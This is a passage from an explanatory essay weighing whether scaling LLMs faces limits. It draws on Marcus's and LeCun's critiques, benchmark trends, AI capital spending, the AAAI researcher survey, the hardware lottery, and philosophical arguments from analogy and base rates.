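His complaint about truthfulness has held up better than the others. In early 2025 he could still point to a paper on tariffs by OpenAI's Deep Research that apparently contained invented numbers, and to tests by Colin Fraser in which models mixed up which teams athletes had played for and when.

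Marcus has since described the essay in ways that are harder to prove wrong. In November 2024 he summarised it as a conjecture that deep learning, "at least as we knew it", would hit a wall and that the field would need new approaches "sooner or later". He told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling wouldn't lead to AGI. It did make that argument, which is still open, but it also suggested that limits were arriving in 2022, and a fair assessment has to count both claims.

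### The slowdown reports of late 2024

In November 2024, better-informed people began to describe a slowdown, in reports collected by the Obsolete Newsletter, a journalist's publication on AI. Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pre-training had plateaued. He said the 2010s had been "the age of scaling" and that researchers were now back in an age of discovery. Three unnamed sources also told Reuters that the leading laboratories had run into delays and disappointing results while trying to outperform GPT-4, which was then nearly two years old.

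The Information, a technology news site, reported on one OpenAI model, called Orion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told staff in May that it would probably be significantly better than the company's last flagship. Employees who tried the finished model said it improved on its predecessors, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. One said it might be no better at coding. OpenAI employees and outside researchers said that companies were running short of high-quality data, and that training on AI-written text made new models resemble the old ones in unhelpful ways.

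These reports are stronger evidence than Marcus had in 2022, because they came from people who had trained larger models and seen the results. But most of these people were anonymous, and those who were named had a stake in the question. The Obsolete Newsletter pointed out that Sutskever's new company had much less money than its rivals, so it suited him to say that scale was no longer the deciding factor. Dario Amodei, whose company was raising money to scale, said that same week that he had seen nothing that led him to expect a slowdown.

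Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, asked at the TED AI conference whether companies were really going to train models costing hundreds of billions or trillions of dollars, and said that "at some point, the scaling paradigm breaks down". He was also promoting a way around the problem: letting a model think for longer before it answers. He said that letting a poker program think for 20 seconds about a hand had improved it as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

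OpenAI's o1 used this approach, but it also had a cost problem. OpenAI published a chart in which o1's score rose steadily each time its thinking time was multiplied by a constant factor, but the time axis did not show actual amounts. If each tenfold increase in thinking time added ten percentage points to a score, going from 50% to 80% would take a thousand times as much computation. The newsletter reported that the cost of running models had fallen nearly a thousandfold in under two years. A fall that size would offset almost all of the increase, so whether shrinking returns stop progress depends on how fast prices fall as well as on the shape of the curve.

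The newsletter's conclusion was narrower than the headlines. It judged that returns to scaling up pre-training were levelling off, not that deep learning as a whole was hitting a wall. It expected AI to keep improving, but more slowly than it had since 2012.

### LeCun's argument that errors accumulate

LeCun's argument that mistakes pile up is different in kind, because it gives a reason why longer tasks should defeat an LLM whatever its size. DT Next reports his comparison with a motorway crash, in which one collision leads to another. If a system gets a fraction e of its steps wrong and corrects none of them, the longest task it can finish half the time is about

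n = 0.69 / e

steps. That is 69 steps when e is 1% and 690 when e is 0.1%.

As LeCun says, for any fixed error rate e there is a task length beyond which the system will usually fail. But halving the error rate roughly doubles that length. To establish a fixed limit, LeCun would have to show that developers can't push e below some level, and the formula gives no reason to think they can't.

LeCun's argument that an LLM's errors compound has the same structure as the old worry about fading error signals. Both rest on the correct observation that the product of many factors smaller than 1 shrinks towards zero. In the 1990s the factors were the slopes of successive layers, and researchers eventually found techniques that kept them close to 1. In an LLM the factors are the chances of getting each step right. Training has been raising them in coding and mathematics, where a program or a proof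 checker can catch mistakes. It is less clear what would raise them in work where nobody finds out for months whether a step was wrong, so LeCun's argument is stronger there.

### Results since the predictions

The table shows how scores have changed since these claims. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder version of Chollet's abstract puzzles. ARC-AGI-3 puts a system into small games without instructions, so it must discover the rules and the goal by acting. GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI's current flagship model.

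| Measure | Earlier score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 142.7 (o1, December 2024) | 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.0% (OpenAI's own table, September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 0.50% (best score at release, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |

A harness is the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, uses its standard harness to compare models from different developers on equal terms.

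The index rose by about 24 points in 21 months, or 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had grown about 90% faster since April 2024 than before. Anyone who concluded from the reports of late 2024 that AI as a whole was about to stall was wrong, and The Obsolete Newsletter's more careful forecast of slower improvement has not held on this measure either.

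The ARC results count against a different claim. Marcus argued from NetHack that neural networks stumble when they can't rely on having seen something similar. The ARC puzzles and games are meant to be unfamiliar, so a rise from under 1% to 62.7% in six months makes it hard to maintain that systems built on neural networks can't cope with novelty.

However, the table is not evidence against the claim that scaling text training has shrinking returns. Since o1, developers have also relied on reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and they do not publish how much each source contributes to each gain. The table might look the same even if Sutskever was right that pre-training had plateaued. The scores do not settle the argument about cost either, because a model can reach a high score at a price few customers would pay.

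Benchmarks also cover only some of the disputed abilities. Most benchmarks use problems whose answers a program can check, the kind that reinforcement learning trains models to solve. Marcus said in early 2025 that the reasoning models had brought gains in areas such as coding and mathematics, without the across-the-board improvement that came with GPT-4. An index made largely of checkable tests can't show whether he was right. It also doesn't measure how often a model invents facts in an ordinary report, whether it can learn a new job over several months, or whether a robot could load a dishwasher.

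LeCun said in the New York Times interview that LLMs "absolutely cannot" plan. ARC-AGI-3 casts some doubt on this, since a player has to work out what its moves will lead to. But LeCun told Mitchell that reinforcement learning works in games and other virtual environments because there are relatively few possible actions and a system can make millions of attempts. The real world does not allow that many attempts, and the system learns very little from each one because a reward is only a single number.

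Since 2016 LeCun has compared learning to a cake, in which learning by prediction is the bulk, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry. Developers of reasoning models have followed a similar recipe, starting with text prediction and ending with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning has turned out to be more useful than LeCun suggested, at least in mathematics and programming, where there are far more possible moves than in Go. His doubts about using it in the physical world, where most animals learn, remain unanswered.

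### Testing at scale

In the 1990s, nobody could test how a large neural network would perform. LeCun recalls that when he joined Bell Labs in 1988, his new colleagues had a collection of about 7,000 handwritten digits, which everyone thought was huge. Even the people who made backpropagation popular had been misled by a small trial. Hinton says that he, Rumelhart and Williams came up with the procedure in 1981, tried it on one problem, found it did not work very well and dropped it. He returned to it in 1985 and found that it worked.

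Developers are now testing LLMs at very large scale, so a failure is stronger evidence of a limit than it was when networks were small. Suppose an observer in 1998 thought there was a 50% chance that neural networks would some day recognise objects in photographs. A small network would probably have disappointed either way, with a probability of perhaps 95% if neural networks would eventually succeed and 99% if they never would. By Bayes' rule, a disappointing result would have raised the observer's probability that they never would from 50% to only 51%.

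An LLM that has trained on most of the available text gives a sharper test. If scaling could ever produce a certain ability, there might be an even chance that it would have done so by now. If the ability is still missing, the probability that scaling will never produce it rises from 50% to about two-thirds. These figures are invented, and the test is imperfect because developers keep changing their methods as they scale. They also can't try the scale they will reach in five years, so the error of the 1990s is still possible.

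If models have been scaled up repeatedly without gaining an ability, sceptics now have better evidence of a limit than anyone had against neural networks in 1998. Of the four weaknesses that Marcus listed in 2022, truthfulness is the most plausible example of such an ability, while reasoning is no longer a plausible one.

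## Which side is neglected today

In the mid-2000s, neural network researchers were short of money, colleagues and computing power, and most of their field thought the method had little future. Today these disadvantages are split between the two sides of the dispute. Companies are spending enormous sums on the computers that LLMs run on, but most of the researchers who answered a 2025 survey doubted that scaling would lead to AGI. Both sides can therefore compare themselves to Hinton, supporters of scaling because expert opinion is against them and sceptics because they have to work without that money.

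### The money behind scaling

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft and Meta are the four largest operators of data centres. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the figures they give investors for capital expenditure, meaning spending on lasting assets such as buildings and machines. At the end of October 2026 they expected to spend $720–740 billion that year, up from the $640 billion or more he counted in January. Between July and September they spent just over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. The Financial Times counted $207 billion for the same quarter, according to Finance.ua's Russian-language article *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. Almost all of the difference comes from Amazon, for which Fitzgerald includes finance leases, long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases.

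Some of this money is unrelated to AI. Amazon also builds warehouses, and its cloud division accounted for only $51 billion of the $79 billion it spent in the quarter. But Alphabet said the vast majority of its spending went on technical infrastructure to support AI.

LeCun sees such sums as a bet on AGI. According to Brown University, he said in his April lecture that an industry with hundreds of billions of dollars behind it was counting on LLMs to reach human-level intelligence, and called this "complete BS". The companies, however, tell investors they are spending because customers want more computing than they can supply. Microsoft's finance chief said so in October, and Google's cloud revenue more than doubled, according to Chittum (2026), in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*. Fitzgerald also counts how often each company mentions superintelligence when presenting its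 results, and found no mentions by Amazon or Alphabet.

Their executives may hope for AGI, but a company whose products are already selling could build all these data centres even if it expected LLMs never to reach AGI. The spending is good evidence of who has computing power, but it doesn't reliably show what anyone believes about the limits of scaling.

The money may not last, either. Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together had $36.4 billion of cash left over after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025. A year later they were $45.2 billion short. Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% in a day after it announced its results, though Chittum reports that investors were also worried about slowing growth in its search business. Both Amazon and Alphabet still expect to spend more in 2027. If investors lose patience, the claim that cost will limit scaling could come true even though the method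 still works.

### The AAAI survey

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, surveyed its community for a report on the future of AI research. Of the respondents, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

Some coverage of this result changes its meaning. The headline of The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* narrows it to language models. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?*, a feature first published by *Nature*, says that the vast majority did not think neural networks alone would be enough. The question about scaling was not exactly about either language models or neural networks alone. Sutton could answer "very unlikely" because he thinks LLMs are the wrong place to start, and still expect a neural network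 to reach AGI. Someone who expects AGI from LLMs plus one new training method might also answer "unlikely", depending on whether they count the new method as a current approach.

The sample is small and mostly academic. AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, of whom 67% gave a university as their main affiliation and 19% a corporate research group. About 20% were students, and 53% were in North America. According to the report's introduction, AI researchers increasingly work in companies because the hardware is easier to get there. University researchers cannot train the largest models, so they have some reason to hope that scale will matter less. Company researchers, who have reason to hope the opposite, were a small part of the sample.

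Respondents also chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% took the questions on reasoning and 31% those on embodied AI, the study of systems that act through a body. If the questions on AGI drew a share in that range, between about 150 and 260 people answered them, too many for chance alone to turn an even split into 76%. But self-selection could have raised the figure if people with strong doubts were keener to answer. The survey is decent evidence that scepticism is common among academic AI researchers, but weak evidence of its exact extent or of opinion inside the companies.

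The AAAI survey is also getting old. Its report came out in March 2025, so respondents answered within months of the first reasoning models and well before any system scored above 60% on ARC-AGI-3. Some have probably changed their minds since.

The answers about reasoning suggest what the sceptics think is missing. Of those who took these questions, 61.8% said that symbolic techniques, the explicit rules that Marcus favours, would have to make up at least half of a system with human-level reasoning. It is unclear what "half" means here. A Scientific American feature classes Python as symbolic and describes a method in which an LLM translates a question into a Python program, which then works out the answer. An LLM that writes and runs its own code might therefore already satisfy some of these respondents.

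The sceptics are in the majority but do not seem to have much control over what the field works on. In *AI Perception vs. Reality*, a chapter of the same report chaired by the roboticist Rodney Brooks, 79% of those who answered disagreed that the public perception of AI matches the reality, and 74% said that hype was driving the direction of research. The chapter's questions were optional, and 36% of the survey's respondents answered them. The chapter warns that this group was self-selected, and people annoyed by hype were probably more likely to take part.

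These answers describe a situation that did not exist in the 1990s, when the researchers who doubted neural networks controlled the conferences and worked mostly on what they believed in. Today, judging by this survey, many academics doubt the approach that gets most of the resources and feel they cannot do much about it. Neural network researchers in the 1990s were a minority without resources, and neither side of the present dispute quite fits that description.

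### Money for rival methods

AMI Labs, LeCun's company, announced it had raised over $1 billion to develop world models, according to Brown University. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, calls this a seed round, a start-up's first substantial funding.

The sum is small next to the spending on data centres. In the third quarter of 2026, the four companies spent $1 billion in less than half a day, on average. But the sum is large by the standards of the neural network revival. Google paid $44 million, less than a twentieth as much, for Hinton's company after the ImageNet win, and AlexNet had needed only two gaming chips.

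What matters for the comparison is whether a rival can afford an experiment large enough to show what its method can do. The 3 × 10²³ operations that a commenter on Byrnes's essay priced at about $200,000 are roughly what went into GPT-3. At that price, a tenth of AMI Labs' money would buy

100,000,000 / 200,000 = 500

times as much computation as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. This may still be less than the largest LLMs now receive, but LeCun could not have bought anything comparable in the 1990s. If world models do badly after a few years of well-funded work, lack of computing power will be a weaker excuse than it was for neural networks.

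AMI Labs is an unusual case because of LeCun's fame, much of which he owes to the success of neural networks. An unknown researcher with an equally good idea would probably find it hard to raise a hundredth as much, and would get little help from grants. Bao and colleagues cite several studies in which grant panels marked down novel proposals in favour of extensions to established work, while journals tended to reward novelty. Hinton's group had the same problem, and the Canadian programme mattered because it was an exception. The best-funded sceptics are therefore a poor guide to how many promising ideas go unfunded.

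Researchers who want to combine neural networks with explicit rules aren't neglected in the old sense either. Scientific American reports that papers on this neurosymbolic approach have multiplied since about 2021, that IBM backs it as a route to AGI, and that Google DeepMind used it in AlphaGeometry, which reliably solves mathematics Olympiad geometry problems. Many supporters of the approach still complain of an "unhealthy monopoly" of neural networks.

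One of their best results makes the historical comparison awkward for them. Jiayuan Mao, an AI researcher who did her doctorate at MIT, built a system that answers questions about where objects are in a picture, such as whether a rubber object is behind a green one. A neural network recognises the objects and a symbolic program reasons about their positions. She says a neural network on its own would need 700,000 training examples to reach 99% accuracy, whereas her system needs a tenth as many and reaches 92% with a hundredth as many.

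Learning a lot from few examples is an advantage, especially for robots, which collect data slowly. But support vector machines had the same advantage over neural networks and lost it when data became plentiful. In this respect Mao's system is more like support vector machines than like the neural networks that were neglected in the 1990s, so the revival is not a reason to expect her approach to outperform others at scale. It may still do so where data stays scarce.

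### The hardware lottery

Rivals may also look worse than they are because of the chips people test them on. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Hooker argues from the early history of computing that such lotteries can delay progress by making good ideas look like failures. She thinks specialised chips make the problem worse by making it more expensive to pursue less established ideas.

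A layer of a neural network repeats one simple calculation many times, which suits GPUs because their thousands of small processors carry out the same instruction on different numbers. A program that has to choose each step based on the result of the previous one leaves most of those processors idle.

Suppose two methods learn equally well from the same amount of computation, and that the error of each after C useful operations is a·C^(−α). One method keeps a chip busy at 50% of its top speed and the other at only 2%. For the same money, the second method gets 25 times fewer useful operations, so its error is higher by a factor of

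25^α

With α = 0.048, the value in the formula for language models that Gwern cited, this is about 1.17. The second method would have 17% higher error in every comparison at equal cost, although nothing is wrong with it as a way of learning. Its supporters would have to spend 25 times as much to match the first method, and few funders would pay that much for a method that keeps getting worse results. The speeds in this example are invented, but chips can easily differ this much in how well they suit different programs.

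Neural networks lost this lottery in the 1990s, when they did badly on the processors available, and won it later, when chips paid for by the games industry happened to suit them. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025), a paper on designing AI hardware and software together, uses AlexNet to show how a good fit between the two can speed up research. It warns that such a fit could now hold back other ideas. Because chip makers optimise for transformers, the field might concentrate on them and neglect text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage in several steps instead of writing it a word at a time. The paper presents this as a danger, not a measured effect. Testing it would require training each kind of model on chips designed for it, and few people can afford to design a chip for the less popular kind.

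The hardware lottery hurts some of today's rivals to LLMs more than others. LeCun's world models use an encoder and a predictor that can both be transformers, so they run well on the chips that companies are buying for LLMs. The data centres of the 2020s could help world models as gaming chips helped AlexNet. Sutton wants a network that learns continually from a single stream of experience, which probably suits the hardware less well, because GPUs work best when they process many examples at once. The case that the lottery hurts an approach is strongest for Chollet's search through programs and Marcus's explicit rules. Scientific American says that neurosymbolic systems might need new kinds of chip to run efficiently.

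*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023), a paper about how language researchers should respond to LLMs, is more optimistic. It points out that researchers can influence hardware design as well as adapt to it. It recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chip, such as those that save time by skipping the zeros in a calculation, before they are widely available. This creates a market for the chips, which gives manufacturers a reason to build them. The advice is sensible, but neural network researchers never had to follow it, since others had already paid to develop the chips they used. A group that needs a new chip today has to persuade a manufacturer whose biggest customers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on LLMs.

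The hardware lottery is also a convenient excuse, because the supporters of any failing method can blame the chips. One way to check is to compare methods by the number of operations or training examples they use, rather than by running time. A method that runs slower than its rivals but uses about as many operations may well be held back by the hardware. If it is behind on both measures and improving more slowly, the chips are probably not the main problem.

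### Who changed course after 2012

A field's leaders can also hold back a new method by staying with what made them successful. Bao and colleagues tried to measure this for the deep learning revolution. They identified 5,359 scientists who had published at least one paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning or the Neural Information Processing Systems conference between 2003 and 2012, and followed their papers at the two conferences until 2022.

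The researchers' central measure is persistence, or how similar a scientist's papers in a given year are to that scientist's earlier ones. A language-processing model converted each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that papers on related subjects had similar lists. Comparing a short text with a longer one typically lowers the similarity score, so the researchers kept the smaller set of papers whole, drew an equal number at random from the larger set, and averaged the results of 1,000 draws. Scores run from 0 to 100 and averaged about 41. A scientist who began to use deep learning on an old problem would get a lower score, because the measure reflects methods as well as subjects.

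For impact they used citations, ranking each paper against the others at the same conference in the same year. They then estimated a model which, in simplified form, is

impact = β·persistence + γ·(persistence after 2012) + controls

The controls include the scientist's results in the previous year, the number and standing of the co-authors, and fixed differences between scientists and between years. The coefficient β measures how persistence was related to impact before the shift, and γ measures how that relationship changed afterwards.

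Before 2013, persistence made no detectable difference to impact. After that, scientists whose persistence was ten points higher had an impact 1.77 percentile points lower, which would move a scientist from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. This difference is small, and persistence alone explained less than 1% of the variation in impact. Persistent scientists also published more, by about 0.28 papers a year for the same ten points, which gave them a reason not to change.

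Previously successful scientists were slower to move, and this was linked more to how much they had published than to how highly their work was cited. Each extra paper in the previous year was associated with a persistence score three to four points higher, while a citation rank 50 percentile points higher was associated with an increase of less than one point. Large teams, and teams whose members had often worked together, also changed less.

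The finding gives some reason to discount the confidence of people who have done well from LLMs. If productive researchers tend to stick with a method whether or not it is about to lose its lead, then leading LLM researchers sticking with LLMs is weak evidence that LLMs will stay ahead. Bao and colleagues studied individual scientists, but companies with popular products have at least as strong a reason to keep using their current methods.

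However, it isn't obvious who the incumbents are. LLM researchers lead the field now, but many of AAAI's respondents made their careers in the methods that neural networks displaced. The AAAI chapter on reasoning describes formal reasoning with guaranteed correctness as "considerably less in vogue" than generative AI, and suggests that researchers should do more to explain its successes. People who are slow to give up an old method would also doubt the new one, so a supporter of scaling can use the same study to discount the 76%. The study supports both arguments about equally well, so it does little to settle whose judgement to trust.

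The measure also groups people who persisted for very different reasons. A neural network researcher who kept working on neural networks after 2012 and someone who stayed with support vector machines would both count as persistent. The study did find that scientists whose earlier work was already close to deep learning published more after 2012 and were, if anything, slightly more persistent, since they had less need to move. Hinton and LeCun are famous for refusing to change course. The average penalty for persistence is therefore weak evidence about a sceptic like Sutton, who may turn out to resemble either group.

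The penalty itself calls for caution, since Bao and colleagues say that none of their designs identifies a causal effect. About a fifth of it disappears when they rank papers only against others on the same topic, because some persistent scientists were working on subjects that had gone out of fashion. In 926 matched pairs of similar scientists, the more persistent ones had an impact about one percentile point lower, which was not statistically significant. Bao and colleagues also mention that senior geologists sometimes accepted plate tectonics faster than their juniors, so while slow incumbents may be common in scientific revolutions, they aren't universal.

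The study's largest limitation for the present debate is that it covers a shift that everyone now knows to have succeeded. Scientists who moved towards deep learning were moving towards the winner. Many researchers have also followed new ideas that came to nothing, and there the people who stayed put were right. Suppose that moving ten points gains a scientist 1.77 percentile points if the new method wins and loses L points if it fails. Moving pays only if the chance that the method will win is greater than

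L / (1.77 + L)

If a failure loses as much as a success gains, the chance of success has to be above one half. If a failure loses only half a point, a 22% chance is enough. The study estimates the gain from a success but cannot estimate the loss from a failure, because deep learning did not fail.

Figures like these would not have helped anyone at the time either. The penalty for persistence was close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and reached its full size only in the following years. Scientists who relied on citation data to decide whether to switch would have had their answer only well after nearly every team in the ImageNet contest had switched.

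## How much one historical case can show

Supporters of scaling and sceptics both start from a case whose outcome they know, point out what it has in common with the present, and conclude that the present will turn out the same way. Philosophers call this an argument from analogy and have worked out some conditions that a good one has to meet.

### Which similarities count

Counting similarities doesn't show how strong an analogy is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the example of the philosopher Thomas Reid, who noted in 1785 that other planets orbit the sun and turn on an axis, as the Earth does, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that these planets had inhabitants too. Adding more similarities would not have improved his argument unless they included the air, water and temperature on which life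 depends.

Mary Hesse, a philosopher of science, proposed stricter conditions in 1966. The two cases must share observable features, those features must have helped to cause the outcome in the known case, and the new case must not lack anything essential to that outcome. The causal condition is the most useful, but it is a little too strict because it would rule out some reasonable inferences. Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with the electricity in his laboratory, such as its colour, crooked path and power to melt metal. He also knew that pointed metal attracted electricity in the laboratory. In 1749 he inferred that it would attract lightning too, although he had no causal theory linking this to the twelve shared properties. It was a reasonable guess, and he called for an experiment to test it.

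Paul Bartha's more recent account keeps the core of Hesse's. The shared features must be clearly connected to the outcome in the known case, and the new case must have no critical difference that would stop that connection from holding.

A similarity between two cases can count against the conclusion of an analogy. Scientists have found microbes in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. The lakes are better evidence for life on the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago than on Mars today, even though Mars today is more like Antarctica, because cold makes life harder.

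Neural networks succeeded despite hostile reviewers and a lack of money, just as the microbes lived despite the cold. A researcher whose papers keep getting rejected therefore resembles LeCun in the 1990s, but rejection did not help LeCun succeed. This weakens Marcus's appeal to ridiculed ideas.

Three things helped neural networks revive. They learned their own features, they kept improving with more data and computation, and both became far more plentiful while researchers fixed the problems with training. On Bartha's conditions, a supporter of scaling has to argue that today's sceptics are again judging a method at too small a scale. A possible critical difference is that developers have already trained LLMs on most of the public text. Someone who expects another method to displace LLMs has to name one that improves faster and a resource it could use better. LeCun can point to video as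 such a resource, but it is harder to say what growing resource would favour Marcus's explicit rules.

An analogy can be used to show that an idea deserves investigation or, more strongly, that it is probably true. Bartha mainly defends the weaker use. The neural network revival easily supports the weak conclusions that LLMs might pass limits most experts believe in and that a method few people work on might overtake LLMs. These conclusions are compatible, and few people on either side would deny them. The dispute is about how likely each one is.

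Nancy Cartwright, another philosopher of science, thinks a single case can sometimes support a general rule, provided the experimenter has enough control over the materials and knows the relevant background. A chemist who carefully measures the melting point of one pure sample does not need to test a thousand more. The neural network revival was not controlled in this way. Data, chips and training techniques all changed within a few years, and nobody can rerun the period without one of them, such as gaming chips, to find out whether it was essential.

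### One analogy or several

People who forecast by analogy tend to stop at the first analogy that supports what they already think. When the US Environmental Protection Agency approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine, its officials relied on Milford Haven in Wales as the most comparable site and did not look for others. Two researchers observed in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. Ten years later a supertanker ran aground there and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

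Green and Armstrong (2004) tell this story in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* before testing whether a more disciplined use of analogies gives better forecasts. They wrote descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguising those whose outcomes people might recognise, and listed three to six possible outcomes for each. In one, artists occupied a gallery to demand money from their government. In another, a country threatened to bomb a dam that its upstream neighbour had built. They e-mailed the descriptions to people with relevant expertise.

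Some of these experts just picked an outcome. Others had to list as many analogous cases as they could, describe the similarities and differences, rate each case's similarity from 0 to 10, and say which possible outcome was closest to what had happened in that case. Green and Armstrong then used the outcome of the case each expert had rated most similar as the forecast.

| Forecasts | Average correct across the eight conflicts |
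|---|---|
| Choosing at random | 28% |
| Experts using unaided judgement | 32% |
| Structured analogies, all experts | 46% |
| Structured analogies, one case listed | 38% |
| Structured analogies, two or more cases listed | 56% |
| Two or more cases, with direct experience of the closest | 60% |

The version that Green and Armstrong published in 2007 has the same main figures. Experts who were asked for analogies but could not think of any were right 34% of the time, so having a single analogy improved accuracy by only about four percentage points. People in the debate over AI limits who rely on the neural network revival alone are using a single analogy.

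The benefit of having several cases does not seem to come from combining them. Green and Armstrong also tried four ways of pooling all the analogies, and these were right only 39% or 40% of the time, less often than the rule that used the closest case. Perhaps experts who think of several cases can choose a better one, or perhaps they know more about the subject. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because Green and Armstrong did not assign the number of analogies at random. The experts also used what they knew badly. In 22 forecasts they went against their own analogies and were right 25% of the time, whereas the mechanical rule applied to the same analogies would have been right 45% of the time.

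Eight conflicts are also a small sample. Structured analogies were right in 92% of forecasts about the dam but only 8% of those about a company takeover, and unaided judgement did better on a nurses' pay dispute. In *Relative performance of methods for forecasting special events*, Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2015) found that the method improved accuracy over unaided judgement by an average of only 5.1%. And forecasting how a strike will end is different from forecasting a technology over decades.

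Still, other cases are easy to list. Someone asking whether scaling will continue could consider Moore's law, which outlasted many predictions of its end. They could also consider airliners, whose speeds rose until the jets of the 1960s and then levelled off, largely because flying faster cost too much. Concorde flew at twice the speed of sound but never replaced slower aircraft. In AI itself, the rule-based "expert systems" of the 1980s attracted heavy business investment and then fell out of favour. These cases end differently, and none is obviously less similar to LLMs than the neural networks of 1998 are.

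### Dismissed approaches that stayed marginal

Green and Armstrong also repeat a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had worked with a small team to design a school curriculum. The members predicted that a proposal would take between 18 and 30 months. Kahneman then asked one of them, who knew many similar projects, how those had gone. The man said that about 40% of the teams had given up and that none of the others had finished in under seven years. Their project took eight years.

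The expert had already known this but had not used it when he made his own prediction. He recalled a base rate, meaning how often something happens across similar cases. For today's rivals to LLMs, the corresponding base rate is how often approaches that most researchers dismiss turn out to work.

Nobody has a reliable count, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 40 approaches were dismissed by most of their field and that 2 of them later succeeded. A dismissed approach then has a 2/40, or 5%, chance of success. Now suppose both successes had produced early working results, and so had 6 of the 38 failures. Among approaches with early results, the chance is

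2 / (2 + 6) = 25%

The neural networks of the 1990s would have been in this better group, since they were used to read cheques and set a record on MNIST. A rival with comparable results today would deserve five times as much confidence as a dismissed approach about which nothing else is known, but it would still probably fail.

Selective memory distorts such estimates. If people remember both successes but only two of the six failures that had early results, they will put the chance of success at 2 in 4, or 50%, twice the true figure. The revival is famous because it succeeded, and few people write histories of promising methods that failed.

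Several approaches to AI had early results or loyal supporters but stayed marginal. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and his team worked on it for decades. John Koza's genetic programming, which breeds computer programs by mutating and recombining them, has designed working electronic circuits. In 2017 Hinton and two colleagues published a version of capsule networks, which group units so that each group can represent an object and its position. Its error on the handwritten digits of MNIST was 0.25%, lower than the 0.4% of Simard's 2003 network. Simard's result was an early sign of a revolution in AI, but few researchers adopted capsule networks.

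Magnus and Callender (2004), in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy*, use a medical example to show why a good sign is not enough when success is rare. In their example, a disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test catches every case but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. About 51 of every 1,000 people tested will test positive, and only one of them will be ill. Someone who tests positive therefore has about a 2% chance of having the disease, although most people would first guess far higher.

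The invented example also applies to the overturned-consensus argument. The experts in the example dismissed 40 approaches and were right about 38 of them. Someone who cites only the two exceptions will think that experts are very bad at judging which approaches will fail, even though they were right in 95% of these dismissals.

However, LLMs do not belong in this group, because they are the leading method and already do a great deal. The useful base rate for them would be how often experts were right when they announced a limit for a leading method. Aschenbrenner's list can't be used to estimate that rate because it contains only failures.

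### How often a dominant method falls

The displacement argument can be put in the same form, again only as an illustration. Suppose there have been two displacements in AI in the past 40 years, from hand-written rules to statistical learning and from support vector machines to deep networks. That is 5% a year. If the rate stays the same, the chance of at least one displacement in the next five years is

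1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

The result depends on what counts as a paradigm. Counting only the move to deep networks gives a rate of 2.5% a year and a five-year chance of about 12%. A count of four changes, including the transformer and reasoning models, gives 10% a year and about 41% over five years. LeCun's proposal would keep neural networks and gradient descent, so the higher figure is arguably the right comparison for it. A sceptic who treats that figure as the chance that deep learning will be replaced is confusing changes within deep learning with a change away from it.

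Even with an agreed definition, two events are too few to estimate a rate precisely. If displacements happen independently at a steady rate, a standard calculation gives a 95% range of roughly 0.24 to 7.2 for the expected number in 40 years. The chance of one in the next five years could then be anywhere from 3% to 59%. Alexander's rule of thumb gives 5/(16 + 5), or 24%, for something on the scale of deep learning, but this is hardly independent confirmation, since both calculations rest on a handful of dates. The history of AI shows that displacement is possible, but it is too short to give a useful estimate of the probability.

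### The argument from discarded theories

In 1895, during a similar debate in Paris, the critic Ferdinand Brunetière declared science at least partly bankrupt, amid complaints that its theories never lasted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science* describes the physiologist Charles Richet's reply, which used a historical example. In 1823 two scientists had written that failed attempts to isolate the colouring matter of blood made it almost certain that nobody ever would. Forty years later chemists had isolated it and were studying it as haemoglobin. Richet concluded that it is unreasonable to claim that people will never answer a given scientific question.

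Brunetière made something like the displacement argument, and Richet made something like the overturned-consensus argument. Both had the whole history of science to draw on, but that did not settle the matter, because each could pick the episodes that suited him.

In 1981 the philosopher Larry Laudan gave the pessimistic side its best-known modern form in an argument against scientific realism, the view that the success of our best theories is good reason to think they are at least roughly true. He listed theories that were successful in their time but later abandoned, including the ideas that heat is a fluid and that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether. He guessed that for every successful theory now thought to describe real things, half a dozen others had turned out not to. At that ratio, a successful theory today would have about a one-in-seven chance of being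 true.

It is unclear where the six-to-one ratio comes from, or whether a theory that went through several versions counts once or many times. The displacement calculation similarly depends on what counts as one paradigm. Laudan's argument, read as a simple induction, also ignores the new evidence for present theories. Few people would consider modern medicine no more credible than the theory that illness comes from an imbalance of bodily fluids, just because both have been widely accepted. In the same way, a forecast about LLMs based only on the fate of support vector machines ignores what LLMs can do.

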